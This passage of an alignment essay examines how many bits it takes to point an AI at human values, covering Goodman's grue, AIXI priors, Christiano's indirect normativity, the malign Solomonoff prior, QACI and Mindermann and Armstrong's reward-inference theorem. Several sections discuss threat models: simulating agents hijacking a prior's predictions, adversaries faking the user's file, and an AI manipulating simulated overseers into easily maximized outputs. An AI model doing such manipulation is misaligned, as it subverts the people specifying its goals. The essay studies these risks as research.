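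The philosopher Nelson Goodman had described a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the rest are blue. In English, "green" is a basic word and "grue" needs a definition that mentions the date. For people whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "green" would need the longer definition. So we can't use the length of a definition to decide which word to use for prediction until we have chosen the basic words.

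In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that when people's use of a word fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural one. He roughly measured a property's naturalness by the length of the chain of definitions connecting it to the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to discover. If he was right, there is a privileged language for measuring descriptions, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice. This would help less with "conclude after reflection" than with "green" or "electron", because the chain from physics to good reflection is very long, and several idealizations of reflection might have chains of about the same length.

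A more practical proposal is to accept any machine if it and a standard machine can each easily imitate the other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider this for AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For a system that only predicts, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

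One construction uses a machine on which every program starts with m extra bits that scramble the agent's first m actions. An agent with a lifetime of m steps then has no reason to prefer one action over another. The proposal excludes this machine if m is large, because the machine needs m bits to imitate the standard one.

This test does not exclude their other construction. For any computable policy, meaning a full account of what an agent does in every situation, one can build a machine that gives high weight to an environment in which any departure from the policy brings zero reward for ever. AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold, such as 0.001, so it never finds out that departing would not have had this effect. With that threshold, this machine needs only 10 bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine can imitate it with a description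 of itself, the policy and the threshold, plus a constant. If the policy is to do nothing, all of these are short. Two machines can therefore be close by this test even though AIXI behaves sensibly on one and does nothing on the other.

Leike and Hutter observe that requiring short imitation programs "just pushes the choice of the UTM [universal Turing machine] to the reference machine". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the result that a bad choice can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and notes that making the agent explore more can alleviate the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong rely on intuition to limit the choice of language. They call a language reasonable if certain basic operations never lengthen a description by more than c bits, where c is a number they "feel is intuitively low enough".

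The interpreter reply doesn't depend on finding a uniquely natural machine, because a plain one is enough for the accounting. Suppose machines U and W can each imitate the other with at most 1,000 extra bits. If the shortest program for V is a million bits long on U, it is at least 999,000 bits long on W, so no 392-bit phrase can be a complete program for V on either machine. If Kolmogorov was right about reasonable machines, the lengths they give for an object of this size all agree to within about 0.1%. A machine can have a much shorter program for V only if the difference is built into the machine.

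The same margin makes fine comparisons worthless. The choice of machine could shift the length of a seven-word pointer by hundreds of bits, so nobody can show that one such pointer is simpler than another. A small difference in bits can also make a large difference in what a system would do, since adding a minus sign to a program for V turns it into a program for the exact opposite of V.

### An interpreter that is already paid for

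The best answer to the interpreter reply is that this accounting is correct but irrelevant, because designers care about how much they still have to write. If a company has already built a system to predict text because people will pay for it, that system contains information about people whether or not anyone uses it to specify values. The designers then have to add only the pointer phrase, so they don't need to count the interpreter's bits.

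Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Occam's Razor* defend the Norse belief in Thor. One points out that the Norse already knew about human beings, so any model they had of the world had to include angry agents, and adding Thor then took only a few more words. Another argues that the Norse would have done badly if they had measured simplicity on Turing machines, because their own language contained useful assumptions about their surroundings. On this view, English is a perfectly good choice of machine.

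Researchers who use language models to compress files face the same choice about what to count. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) reports a raw compression rate, which ignores the size of the model, and an adjusted rate, which includes it. The program for a conventional compressor is at most a few kilobytes long, so including it barely changes the rate. Large language models have far worse adjusted rates because the space they save on a single gigabyte of data cannot offset their own size. The raw rate is appropriate only if sender and receiver both already have the model, as the hospital already has a reference genome.

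The paper also describes a third method, which counts only the training script and the bits needed to send the data. Sender and receiver can both start with the same untrained model and train it identically on each piece of data as it is sent. The sender never needs to send the trained model, because the receiver trains an identical copy. In the terms used for pointers, the designers write the script, and the interpreter gets most of its content from side information.

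*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly recommends that, for prediction, existing knowledge, at the extreme all of science, be put in front of the data to be predicted. The combined string is then so long that the choice of machine makes little difference. Knowledge that might otherwise have been built into a convenient machine is instead supplied as data that anyone can inspect.

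This answer changes what a defender of the pointer argument has to prove. If the length of W isn't counted, the relevant length is K(V|W, D), the length of V given the interpreter W and the data D about people. This length can be small even if the first two premises of the interpreter reply are true, namely that a phrase needs an interpreter and that the interpreter contains the missing information.

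The length then depends on whether the interpreter's concepts include the intended one. If they do, 20 bits are enough to select it from a million concepts, and 50 bits are enough to select it from about 10^15. If they don't, the designers have to construct it from the concepts that are there, and K(V|W, D) could still be most of a million bits.

Training a system for prediction favours whatever concepts improve its predictions. For human text, these probably include what people say they want, what they regret and which arguments change their minds. It is less clear that they include what people would conclude after reflecting well. A model can correctly predict what someone will say after a long discussion without assessing whether the discussion went well. The person may have been flattered or worn down into saying it.

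The Norse already had the concept of an angry agent because it helped them predict their neighbours, but it was the wrong concept for lightning. Better observations eventually corrected them. Observation may not correct a wrong concept of values, since Mindermann and Armstrong prove that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. Whether trained models have acquired the intended concept is an empirical question. Even if a model has, its designers need a way to check that their phrase selects that concept and not a similar one, because the wrong concept would take no more bits to select.

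## Picking out "these humans"

Before an interpreter can work out what "these humans" would conclude, it has to find them. How many bits that takes depends on what the system starts with, though this seems to be the step in the pointer argument that needs the fewest, because the people already exist and the designers only have to say which ones they mean.

### Coordinates for a brain

Suppose the system has a complete map of the observable universe, past and present. Its volume today is about 4×10^80 cubic metres. A brain fills roughly a litre, or 10^−3 cubic metres, so the map has room for 4×10^83 brain-sized boxes. The number of bits needed to pick out one box is:

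log2(4×10^83) ≈ 278

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4×10^17 seconds, so specifying the time to the second takes another 59 bits. Position and time together take fewer than 340 bits, compared with 392 bits for the seven-word phrase in plain text.

The figure is small because each extra bit halves the region that remains. About 198 of the 278 bits locate the Earth, and the other 80 pick out a brain on it. Shrinking the box to the size of an atom would add only 90 more. If "these humans" means everyone alive, an Earth-sized box is enough. Selecting one person from a numbered list of all eight billion would take only 33 bits, but a program that compiles such a list from the map must contain a test for what counts as a human.

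### What the map already contains

The coordinates are short only for a reader who has the map. The observable universe is, by definition, the region from which light has had time to reach us, so any map of it is centred on the Earth. A reader who knows this can look in the middle and doesn't need the 198 bits, but only because the mapmaker already used the Earth's position. A map drawn without reference to us would have to cover the whole universe, which may be much larger. This might not lengthen the coordinates much, as a millionfold increase in volume adds just 20 bits. If the universe is infinite, however, no fixed number of bits can label every box, so the code has to give some boxes shorter labels than others.

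If we are given the map, we also don't have to specify the laws of physics. A program that generated the map would need those laws and the universe's initial conditions. People who make this kind of estimate often assume that the laws would fit in a fairly short program. That seems plausible, but nobody has a complete set of laws, so we can't count the bits.

Specifying our branch of quantum history could take far more bits. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for events such as the decay of an atom. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch. A program that runs the laws then produces all the branches and must still specify which one is ours. Specifying the outcomes of a billion independent events, each with two equally likely results, takes a billion bits. If quantum chance produced Bennett's frozen accidents, the information about them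 is in the bits that specify our branch.

If human values are complex and the rest of the description is short, then by the chain rule most of the bits must come from specifying the branch. The 340-bit estimate leaves those bits out because the map includes only one branch.

*Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* describes a person's own thoughts in the same way, by first describing a universe and then pointing to the network of causes in it that makes up the thoughts. The essay argues that no other description is as concise for someone who has seen enough of the universe. It adds that pointing is easier if the universe contains many copies of the same brain. A million copies would shorten the description by 20 bits, because it could point to any of them.

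Even once the branch is settled, the coordinates pick out only a litre of matter. To find out what a person would conclude, a system also needs a way to interpret that matter as a mind that can answer new questions.

### Christiano's definition of 2012

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to get such a model from data. He thought his formalization of indirect normativity was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The definition has four steps:

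1. Record data from a person, such as brain scans.
2. Search by brute force for the simplest program that reproduces the data. This program, H, is the model of the person.
3. Run H in a hypothetical setting where the person can use T, a computer with unlimited time and memory.
4. Take the number that this process finally outputs as the utility, U, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The unlimited computer is easy to specify. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, his short summary of the proposal, Christiano says a mathematical definition of a Turing machine would be enough, or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory. He expects the person to begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community to work with, perhaps made up of emulations of other people. Whether they would then reach good conclusions depends on the choice of reflection procedure,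 which also adds to the description length.

U can depend on what the AI does because the people in the hypothetical setting can simulate the AI and score its behaviour. One commenter worried that the AI might then find ways to make these people output something easy to maximize. Another replied that the program should take no input from the AI. Christiano answered that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because this is how they would control it.

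No computer could carry out the four steps. The search in step 2 would require computing Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible, and step 3 has no time limit. Christiano hoped the AI could reason about U without calculating it, much as mathematicians prove things about numbers too large to write out. An AI that reasons as well as we do would realize, for example, that torturing people probably leads to a low U.

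The definition is short apart from the data, but the data limit how detailed H can be. A program can reproduce a recording by printing it, so the shortest program that does so is at most a constant longer than the recording. Everything H would do in the new setting has to follow from that many bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, an hour of a person's behaviour comes to 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, whereas a genome and a century of experience might hold gigabytes. Brain scans would supply far more data, but H would also have to reproduce all the noise in them.

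Christiano has argued that the fragility of minds makes it easier to specify a person precisely. A brain simulation with a small error soon makes bad predictions, so observations quickly rule it out. This works only if the observations cover the kind of thinking the person will do in the hypothetical setting.

A commenter on the summary found a case in which the definition still picks out the right U but is useless to the AI. In this case, a cryptographic hash replaces the scans. The hash is easy to compute from the scans but infeasible to reverse, and it is long enough that no other data will match it. The definition begins with a brute-force search that recovers the scans, so U is unchanged. The definition's length hardly changes either, because a hash that rules out every simpler set of data has to be about as long as the compressed scans. But an AI that cannot reverse the hash can't work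 out from the definition that torture is probably bad.

Christiano answered that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or just ask. The commenter doubted that an AI with realistic computing power could form a usable model of a human even from the plain scans. The commenter also thought asking would not help much, because nobody knows how to formalize what "torture" means. The objection seems right if the AI has only the definition to work from. But Christiano's answer relies on knowledge that the AI gets from elsewhere, which makes that knowledge part of the interpreter.

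Another commenter asked what would happen if people's real values are partly selfish. The simulated people would eventually realize this and direct the AI to benefit themselves instead of the biological humans who supplied the data. The commenter suspected that coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem. A scan can reproduce someone's concern for "me" without settling who "me" is.

### When the shortest program describes something else

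Step 2 assumes that the simplest program for a person's data is a model of that person. Christiano (2011) explained why it might not be in *Hazards for formal specifications*, four months before he published the definition.

The first hazard is that locating the scanner takes so few bits that simulating the whole universe may be the shortest way to reproduce the scans. Suppose, for illustration, that the universe is deterministic and that its laws and starting conditions take 10,000 bits to describe. Pointing to the scanner takes under 340 more, and describing how to read its output takes another 10,000, for a total of about 20,000 bits. A separate model of the person might take a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, so a search for the shortest program would return the universe simulation. Christiano objects that we would have learned nothing about the human alone. The program reproduces what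 the person did in the scanner, but it has no obvious place to insert a different room, a new question or an unlimited computer.

The second hazard is that the shortest program might describe another agent that is simulating the person. With far greater resources, this agent could predict what the person will say and change the person's surroundings to get a different result. Its output could match the scans perfectly for as long as they last. But the definition depends on what H does afterwards, in a setting nobody has recorded, where the agent could output whatever suited it.

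The person being modelled could also cause problems if they follow timeless decision theory. An agent following this theory chooses as though it were deciding the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including in other people's models of it. Such an agent might realize that someone is trying to specify its behaviour and adjust its output in response. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might remove individual hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

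These hazards are part of a more general problem with the universal distribution, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised as a starting point for prediction. It gives each string the probability that a universal machine will output it when fed random bits. The probability that those bits spell out a particular n-bit program is 2^−n, so each extra bit halves a program's weight, and the shortest programs for a string usually contribute most of its probability. Prediction uses the programs that match the data so far and weights their continuations by the same probabilities. Christiano's step 2 keeps only the simplest of these programs.

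*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay by Mark Xu, argues that many of these programs contain agents with preferences. A lawful universe can take very few bits to describe. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule can produce rich patterns. If agents evolve in such a universe and realize that someone elsewhere is using the universal distribution to make decisions, they have a reason to influence its predictions. They can do this by controlling whatever part of their universe the program reads as its output.

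Such a roundabout program could be shorter than an honest one because it may need fewer bits to pick out the right record. The honest program describes our universe and then uses some 340 bits to locate the scanner. The agents would concentrate on imitating records that somebody is using for an important decision. If they could narrow these down to a million, choosing one would take 20 bits. They would then save about 300 bits on location, and the universal distribution would favour their program by a factor of 2^300, unless specifying their universe and its output took at least 300 bits more than specifying ours. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has reliable ones.

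The choice of universal machine matters here too. Xu suggests that the agents should look for users whose version of the distribution gives the agents' universe a very short description. In the comments on *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells the argument with our own civilization in the agents' place. Our civilization survives for an extremely long time, spreads through the universe and comes to believe it is living in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal distribution. He admits the story is not particularly realistic.

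One reply is that this isn't an attack. If the universal distribution is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives high probability to being in a simulation whose owners interfere, then we should take that possibility seriously. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts its author's earlier support for this view. Even if the view is correct, it doesn't rescue step 2, because someone who wants to know what a particular person would conclude gains nothing from an accurate belief that a simulator controls the answer.

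*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal distribution, so agents inside a program cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. This is true of exact calculation, but Christiano's definition already requires an AI that can draw useful conclusions about a U it cannot compute. If an AI can do that, agents in a simulated universe might be able to do the same with the universal distribution.

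### From exact code to answerable questions

The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is about getting an AI to report what it knows, defines utility differently from Christiano's 2012 version. When a reader asked why he had changed the definition, Christiano replied that the 2012 version aimed to be precise enough to write as code that would output the utility if it ran for a very long time. His main concern was that an AI could be capable enough to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the hypothetical people in it lived so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

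The newer definition uses answers to questions about the future. These questions should be easy for the AI to answer, because they combine simple predictions about humans with the kind of forecasts any power-seeking AI must be able to make. The people in these questions live in the real world, where their AI protects them. They can delegate decisions to their later selves, who can delegate again. They can also hand a decision to a digital process that predicts hypothetical people, but the definition doesn't require this.

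With this definition, the designers can pick out "these humans" through the AI's world model, the internal representation with which it predicts its surroundings, because the AI already represents those people there. The designers no longer need to specify a program that reproduces scans or describe an unlimited computer. The relevant length is therefore K(V|W, D), the description length needed to select something from an existing interpreter W. However, the definition has no exact meaning without an AI that answers the questions truthfully, and getting truthful answers is the problem that the 2021 report set out to solve.

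The reader who had asked about the change objected that a long chain of delegation might end with a person in a future the AI considers very unlikely, and that the AI could seek power without predicting such a person well. Christiano answered that everyone in the chain should be very similar to the people who will actually exist. The reader also asked how someone at the end of the chain, busy with their own life, could advise people in the present. Christiano would ask them only what they want their own future to be like. If the AI could not give them that, it would count against the path the AI took to get there.

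He acknowledged that the strong form of this idea probably doesn't work. People at the end of the chain might grow wiser and realize that something in their past was bad. Reporting it would steer the AI towards a different history, in which they would never exist, so they might prefer to keep quiet. He saw no clear way to handle this, but he thought many other ways of defining values have a worse version of the same problem.

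### Using a file as the address

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) proposal keeps the exact mathematics but uses a computer file in place of a model of the person. In Leake's example, a user's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and the user then spends some time writing an answer in another file. Later, an AI receives the goal of doing whatever the answer would have recommended if the question file had instead contained a request for a utility function, followed by enough spaces to fill the gigabyte.

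The random data serve as an address. A random string of even a thousand bits is very unlikely to turn up by chance anywhere else in the observable universe, and a one-gigabyte file contains eight billion. The file therefore identifies a place, a time and a branch of quantum history without a coordinate system. The address is long, but the computer generates it, so it takes the designers almost no effort.

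The user doesn't have to solve ethics in one sitting. The answer can be a mathematical expression that contains another QACI query whose question is the user's notes. A long chain of hypothetical users can then continue the work, each passing up to a gigabyte of notes to the next.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, work out how to find the file. They consider the universes that a universal quantum Turing machine could run. In each one, they look for a pair of programs, f and g. Given a complete state of the world, f separates the file from everything else, and g puts the two back together. Given a different file of the same length, g outputs a version of the world that contains the new file. The pair counts only if f can recover every substituted file from the world that g produces.

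Many pairs will pass this test, so Leake and Persson give more weight to those that are simple and fast, and to substituted worlds that share more of their past with the original. In one version of their simplicity measure, a program of l bits that produces an object after n steps adds this much to the object's weight:

1 / (2^l × (n+1))^2

Each extra bit of length cuts the contribution to a quarter, and doubling a long running time has roughly the same effect. The penalty on running time makes the measure stricter than Kolmogorov complexity, which depends only on length.

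The description of everything else in the world doesn't count toward the total, however long it is. Different searches can also share information, which is then counted only once. For example, they might share a description of how to read a certain laptop's memory from the underlying physics, and each search would then add only a date and a range of memory. The total is the earlier location estimate plus the length of the instructions for reading the matter.

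Each answer must also begin with a signature of 2^31 bits, which a compute-intensive hash function derives from the answer and the question together. A stretch of memory that only looks like an answer will almost certainly lack the right signature. The search for a file also keeps only the world-states with the highest weight in the relevant past or future. Leake and Persson intend this to select the closest ones in time, so that the search does not pick up a copy of the file that an adversary makes later.

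These measures may not be enough. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* predicts that this kind of extraction will return "garbage" in the great majority of other worlds, and expresses the hope that the correct cases will outweigh the noise. The quantum branch is another difficulty. Leake and Persson hope that their physics will not give our world an exponentially small weight, but a thousand fair two-way splits would leave a single branch with a weight of 2^−1000. The result then depends largely on whether rival locations for the same file have even less weight.

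One critic argued that somewhere in a large enough multiverse, aliens are faking the scenario for every possible file. This is Christiano's second hazard, with a file in place of brain scans. Leake was not confident that unique personal data would prevent it, and suggested cryptography as a possible defence. A signature rules out accidental matches, but it may not stop an adversary who can simulate the user and compute the same hash.

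The critic also worried that during the interval the user could die in an accident or spill coffee on the keyboard, and that the AI might interpret the resulting gibberish as mathematics. Leake proposed putting slightly different questions to a thousand copies of the user and filtering out garbled replies. This would help with accidents, but it would do less against a hostile AI that someone builds in one of the hypothetical worlds, since, as Leake conceded, such an AI could hack all the copies.

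Leake and Persson believe that their formalization has most of the critical details filled in. They have not settled how to combine an action's scores from different candidate locations, or how to check that f and g do not compute the expensive hash themselves. Using QACI would also require a way to make an AI pursue a goal written as a formula, and even a sympathetic commenter noted that nobody can train an AI to have an arbitrary goal. The formula also does not correct the answer file, so if the user writes down something other than what they want, even a flawless search for the file will return the mistake.

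## Inferring values from behaviour

Suppose the search for the person succeeds completely. The system then has their policy and can predict what they would do in every situation, including ones that will never arise. This isn't enough to identify their values, because people make mistakes and the policy includes those mistakes. The system also has to separate what the person wants from how well they pursue it.

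Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018 that an agent's policy does not determine how to divide it into a reward function and a planner, and that a preference for simple explanations does not identify the right division. It is less clear what this implies about the length of a pointer to human values, because the information that behaviour cannot supply might still take very few bits to write down.

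### Planners and rewards

In this model, a person has a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants to take it. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows. Someone with that planner and reward function would do exactly what this person does.

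Every reward function R belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π. The behaviour therefore gives no grounds for excluding any R. Mindermann and Armstrong regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Other ambiguities in learning rewards are milder than not knowing the planner. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. If an agent is perfectly rational, several reward functions may fit what it does in one environment, but observing it in more environments rules some of them out. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the policy π already specifies what the agent does in all of them. The possible harm is also large, because whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, there is some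 reward function under which its choice falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The planner that ignores its input seems contrived, and the usual way to rule out contrived explanations is Occam's razor. Accepting only the shortest compatible pairs might exclude them.

### Three pairs that fit anyone

They don't drop out. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three pairs, which they call degenerate, that need no insight into the person:

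1. The indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner outputs π for every reward function, and the reward for every action is 0. On this account the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway.
2. The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function, R_π, is 1 for the action that π takes in each situation and 0 for all others, so the greedy planner reproduces π.
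3. The anti-greedy planner with the reward −R_π. This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do and always does what they hate most.

To see how short these pairs are, let m be the length of the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R). Add instructions that apply p to R to get π, build a planner that returns π for every input, and output it with a reward of zero. The added instructions are the same for everyone, so their length is a constant, a:

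K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ m + a

The same method works for the other two pairs. Fixed instructions can build R_π from π by checking whether a given action is the one π takes, and the greedy planner is just a loop that compares rewards. All three pairs are therefore within a constant of the shortest compatible pair. (This assumes a language in which these basic operations are short, which excludes rigged machines.)

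Any pair also has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then applies p. If −p receives −R, the two minus signs cancel and the output is p(R), which is π. So (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. The change takes some fixed number of bits, d, and making it twice restores the original pair, so:

|K(p, R) − K(−p, −R)| ≤ d

This holds for every pair, including the one that describes the person correctly. An AI that settled on the mirror image would work toward the opposite of what the person wants.

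Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner doesn't use its input and so runs about as fast as π itself. Limiting only the reward function's length fails because a zero reward is as short as possible. Limiting only the planner's length also fails, since the greedy planner is very short.

### Someone who eats cake every day

Consider someone who eats a slice of cake every day and tells their friends every day that they want to stop. Eating and talking are both part of the policy, so a compatible pair has to reproduce both. At least six kinds of pair can do this:

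| What the person wants | How they pursue it | What an AI serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Good health, and to a lesser extent cake | Sensibly, except that they give in to whatever is in front of them | Help them stop |
| Cake, and the approval they get for saying they want to stop | Without mistakes | Keep the cake coming |
| Nothing | Indifferently, with the same behaviour for any reward | Anything at all |
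| To do exactly what they do | Greedily | Keep their behaviour as it is |
| To do anything except what they do | Anti-greedily | Stop them doing whatever they would have done |
| Bad health, and to a lesser extent no cake | By reversing every reward and then planning as in the first row | Ruin their health, preferably without cake |

The last row reverses the first. This person wants to be ill but plans so perversely that they look after themselves almost all the time, and eating cake each day is one of the few things they do that serves their goal.

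Most people would choose the first row, perhaps after considering the second. An AI that knew only the policy would have no reason to prefer it, since every row predicts the same cake and the same words. Asking the person for more detail wouldn't help, because the policy already includes whatever they would say. Armstrong has argued more generally that a statement about one's own wants is an act like any other, and that an AI needs some assumption about when such statements are truthful.

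### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that the account on which the cake eater wants nothing is about as short as any account can be. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer. Their conjecture is that a "reasonable" pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum length.

The conjecture matters more than the theorem for the length of a pointer. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute π from it, so the chain rule holds here as an equation, up to a logarithmic term:

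K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π)

The degenerate pairs are about as long as π, so their second term is close to zero. The reasonable pair is longer by K(p, R | π), the number of bits someone would still need after learning everything the person would ever do. If the system has only behavioural data, the pointer argument works only if that number is small, and the conjecture is that it is large.

The arguments for the conjecture are qualitative. One is that human biases are detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, the pair implies how much the person loses in each situation by not acting optimally, an amount that is constant in the degenerate pairs. But the policy already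 contains every distorted bid, so the detail makes both the policy and the pair long. The detail adds to K(p, R | π) only if no short rule can recover the undistorted preference from the bids.

Mindermann and Armstrong give evidence that people's judgements of behaviour and values vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values. So a specific verdict on what counts as a mistake carries information about who made it and when that isn't in the policy of the person being judged. But designers would need to supply that information only where the choice of verdict matters. If a million different verdicts were all acceptable, they could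 use the shortest.

Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have searched for an explicit rule for thousands of years without success. This is weak evidence about the rule's length, since a short program can be very hard to find.

The designers need only the reward function R, not the pair (p, R). A commenter on an essay by Armstrong about the same result pointed out that the planner p could be complex while R was fairly simple. If most of the extra bits describe the quirks of human planning, K(R | π) could be small even though K(p, R | π) is large.

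### Could the intended pair be the shortest?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the theorem does not rule out that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs are short because they contain the shortest program for π, and that program might itself work by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function. Every degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair plus a few more instructions, so a search that started with the shortest programs would reach the intended pair first.

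Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. One could instead use empty initial conditions and a single law that this history happens, or treat the whole history as the initial conditions and use laws that do nothing. By the same reasoning as before, both are at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no use in physics. One can also add pairs of cancelling minus signs to any theory, but Kokotajlo expected a search for short programs to avoid them.

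The objection about the minus signs has some merit. If they took 20 bits, the universal distribution would make the mirror image about a million times less likely. But this helps only if the description language makes a mostly sensible planner easier to express than a mostly perverse one, and changing the language could easily shift the balance by more than 20 bits.

Armstrong replied that physics is different because physicists are trying to predict what happens. With unlimited data and reasoning they could do so completely, whereas someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which part of the behaviour to serve. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need the division into laws and conditions, to work out what would have happened if things had been different. That is true, but a policy already includes what the person would do if things were different. Two compatible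 pairs imply the same behaviour in all of those cases, so no experiment on the person's behaviour could provide evidence for one over the other.

Armstrong explained why the intended pair should be longer by comparing two fully compressed files. The first file unzips to an image and perhaps a small blank one. The second file unzips to the same image and a large, complicated one. If the complicated image is at least partly independent of the shared image, the second file must be bigger. The shared image stands for the policy, and the complicated one for the facts about which parts of the policy are biases.

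Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but denied that it settled anything, because the second image adds nothing to the file if a short program can derive it from the first. Armstrong agreed that such a program could exist, but he took the failure to find one as evidence against it and noted that no simple manipulation of the policy produces anything suitable.

So they disagree about the size of K(p, R | π), and neither has a proof. Kokotajlo argued only that Mindermann and Armstrong had not ruled out the intended pair being the shortest, and he didn't believe that it was. He suspected that a mature theory of the brain would have many components instead of a planner and a reward, and that people would then have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to. I think this is the likelier outcome, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour would then have no part labelled as their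 values.

Kokotajlo gives an example similar to the cake eater. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously. Either they do care, and a long list of special excuses explains how they give, or they want other people to think they care. The second explanation is much shorter. Anyone who accepts it because it is shorter is using Occam's razor to infer preferences. Thinking that the person might still sincerely care relies on something other than simplicity.

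If Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, K(p, R | π) would be a handful of bits, and the pointer argument's premise would hold for complete data about behaviour. Designers would still have to supply those bits. One of them might choose between the intended pair and its mirror image, and designers with no independent idea of what the person values could not tell whether to write 0 or 1.

### Normative assumptions

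Inferring values from behaviour requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that cannot be learned from observation. People must share many of them, because they often agree about what others want and what mistakes those people make.

According to Armstrong, two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but pairs that are almost as bad would remain, such as one whose planner is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. Excluding those takes more information, and he expects that anyone who excluded every bad pair this way would end up specifying the right one by hand.

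A commenter on Armstrong's essay was more optimistic. The commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning. Any reward function on which they would rather have stabbed themselves is clearly wrong, so this one example rules out a huge number of them. The commenter proposed collecting many examples of things people did and things they avoided, then training a system to find a short reward function that gives high scores to the things people did and low scores to the things they avoided.

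This might work well for knives. For the cake eater, someone has to decide whether to count eating the cake as a good example in the data. If everything the person does counts as good, the method favours a reward for eating cake. If the designers mark the cake as a mistake, they have supplied the answer themselves. The number of examples they would need depends on how well the system generalizes from them, which the theorem doesn't address.

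Armstrong argues that the task looks easy because people cannot switch off their theory of mind, the everyday ability to attribute wants and beliefs to others. The division into wants and mistakes is simple given that ability but complex without it, and the ability itself is very hard to write as code. In description-length notation, if T is a human theory of mind, K(p, R | π, T) may be small while K(p, R | π) is large. The difference is information that T contributes as part of the interpreter.

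### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns behaviour, so one response is to look at the process that produces the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both predict the call.

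We could distinguish them by examining Alice's algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. But this relies on knowing that a certain variable stands for her chance of winning, and variables in a brain don't have helpful names as they do in a program.

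Sometimes even fully understanding an agent's algorithm is not enough to determine its values. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider flips the switch again. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch sets it free. Or the switch might change what it enjoys. All three descriptions fit everything there is to know about how the agent works.

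In MetaEthical.AI, June Ku tries to state the missing assumptions exactly. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The AI then looks for a decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes, compresses its behaviour as well as possible, and interprets the person charitably. After that, it assigns meanings to the algorithm's symbols, starting with sense data and building up by logical and causal combination.

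The requirement to match the brain's structure would exclude the indifferent planner, unless the brain really is a lookup table. It would not exclude the mirror image, because relabelling every positive value as negative leaves the causal structure unchanged. Charity is needed to exclude the mirror image, because that interpretation makes the person almost perfectly irrational.

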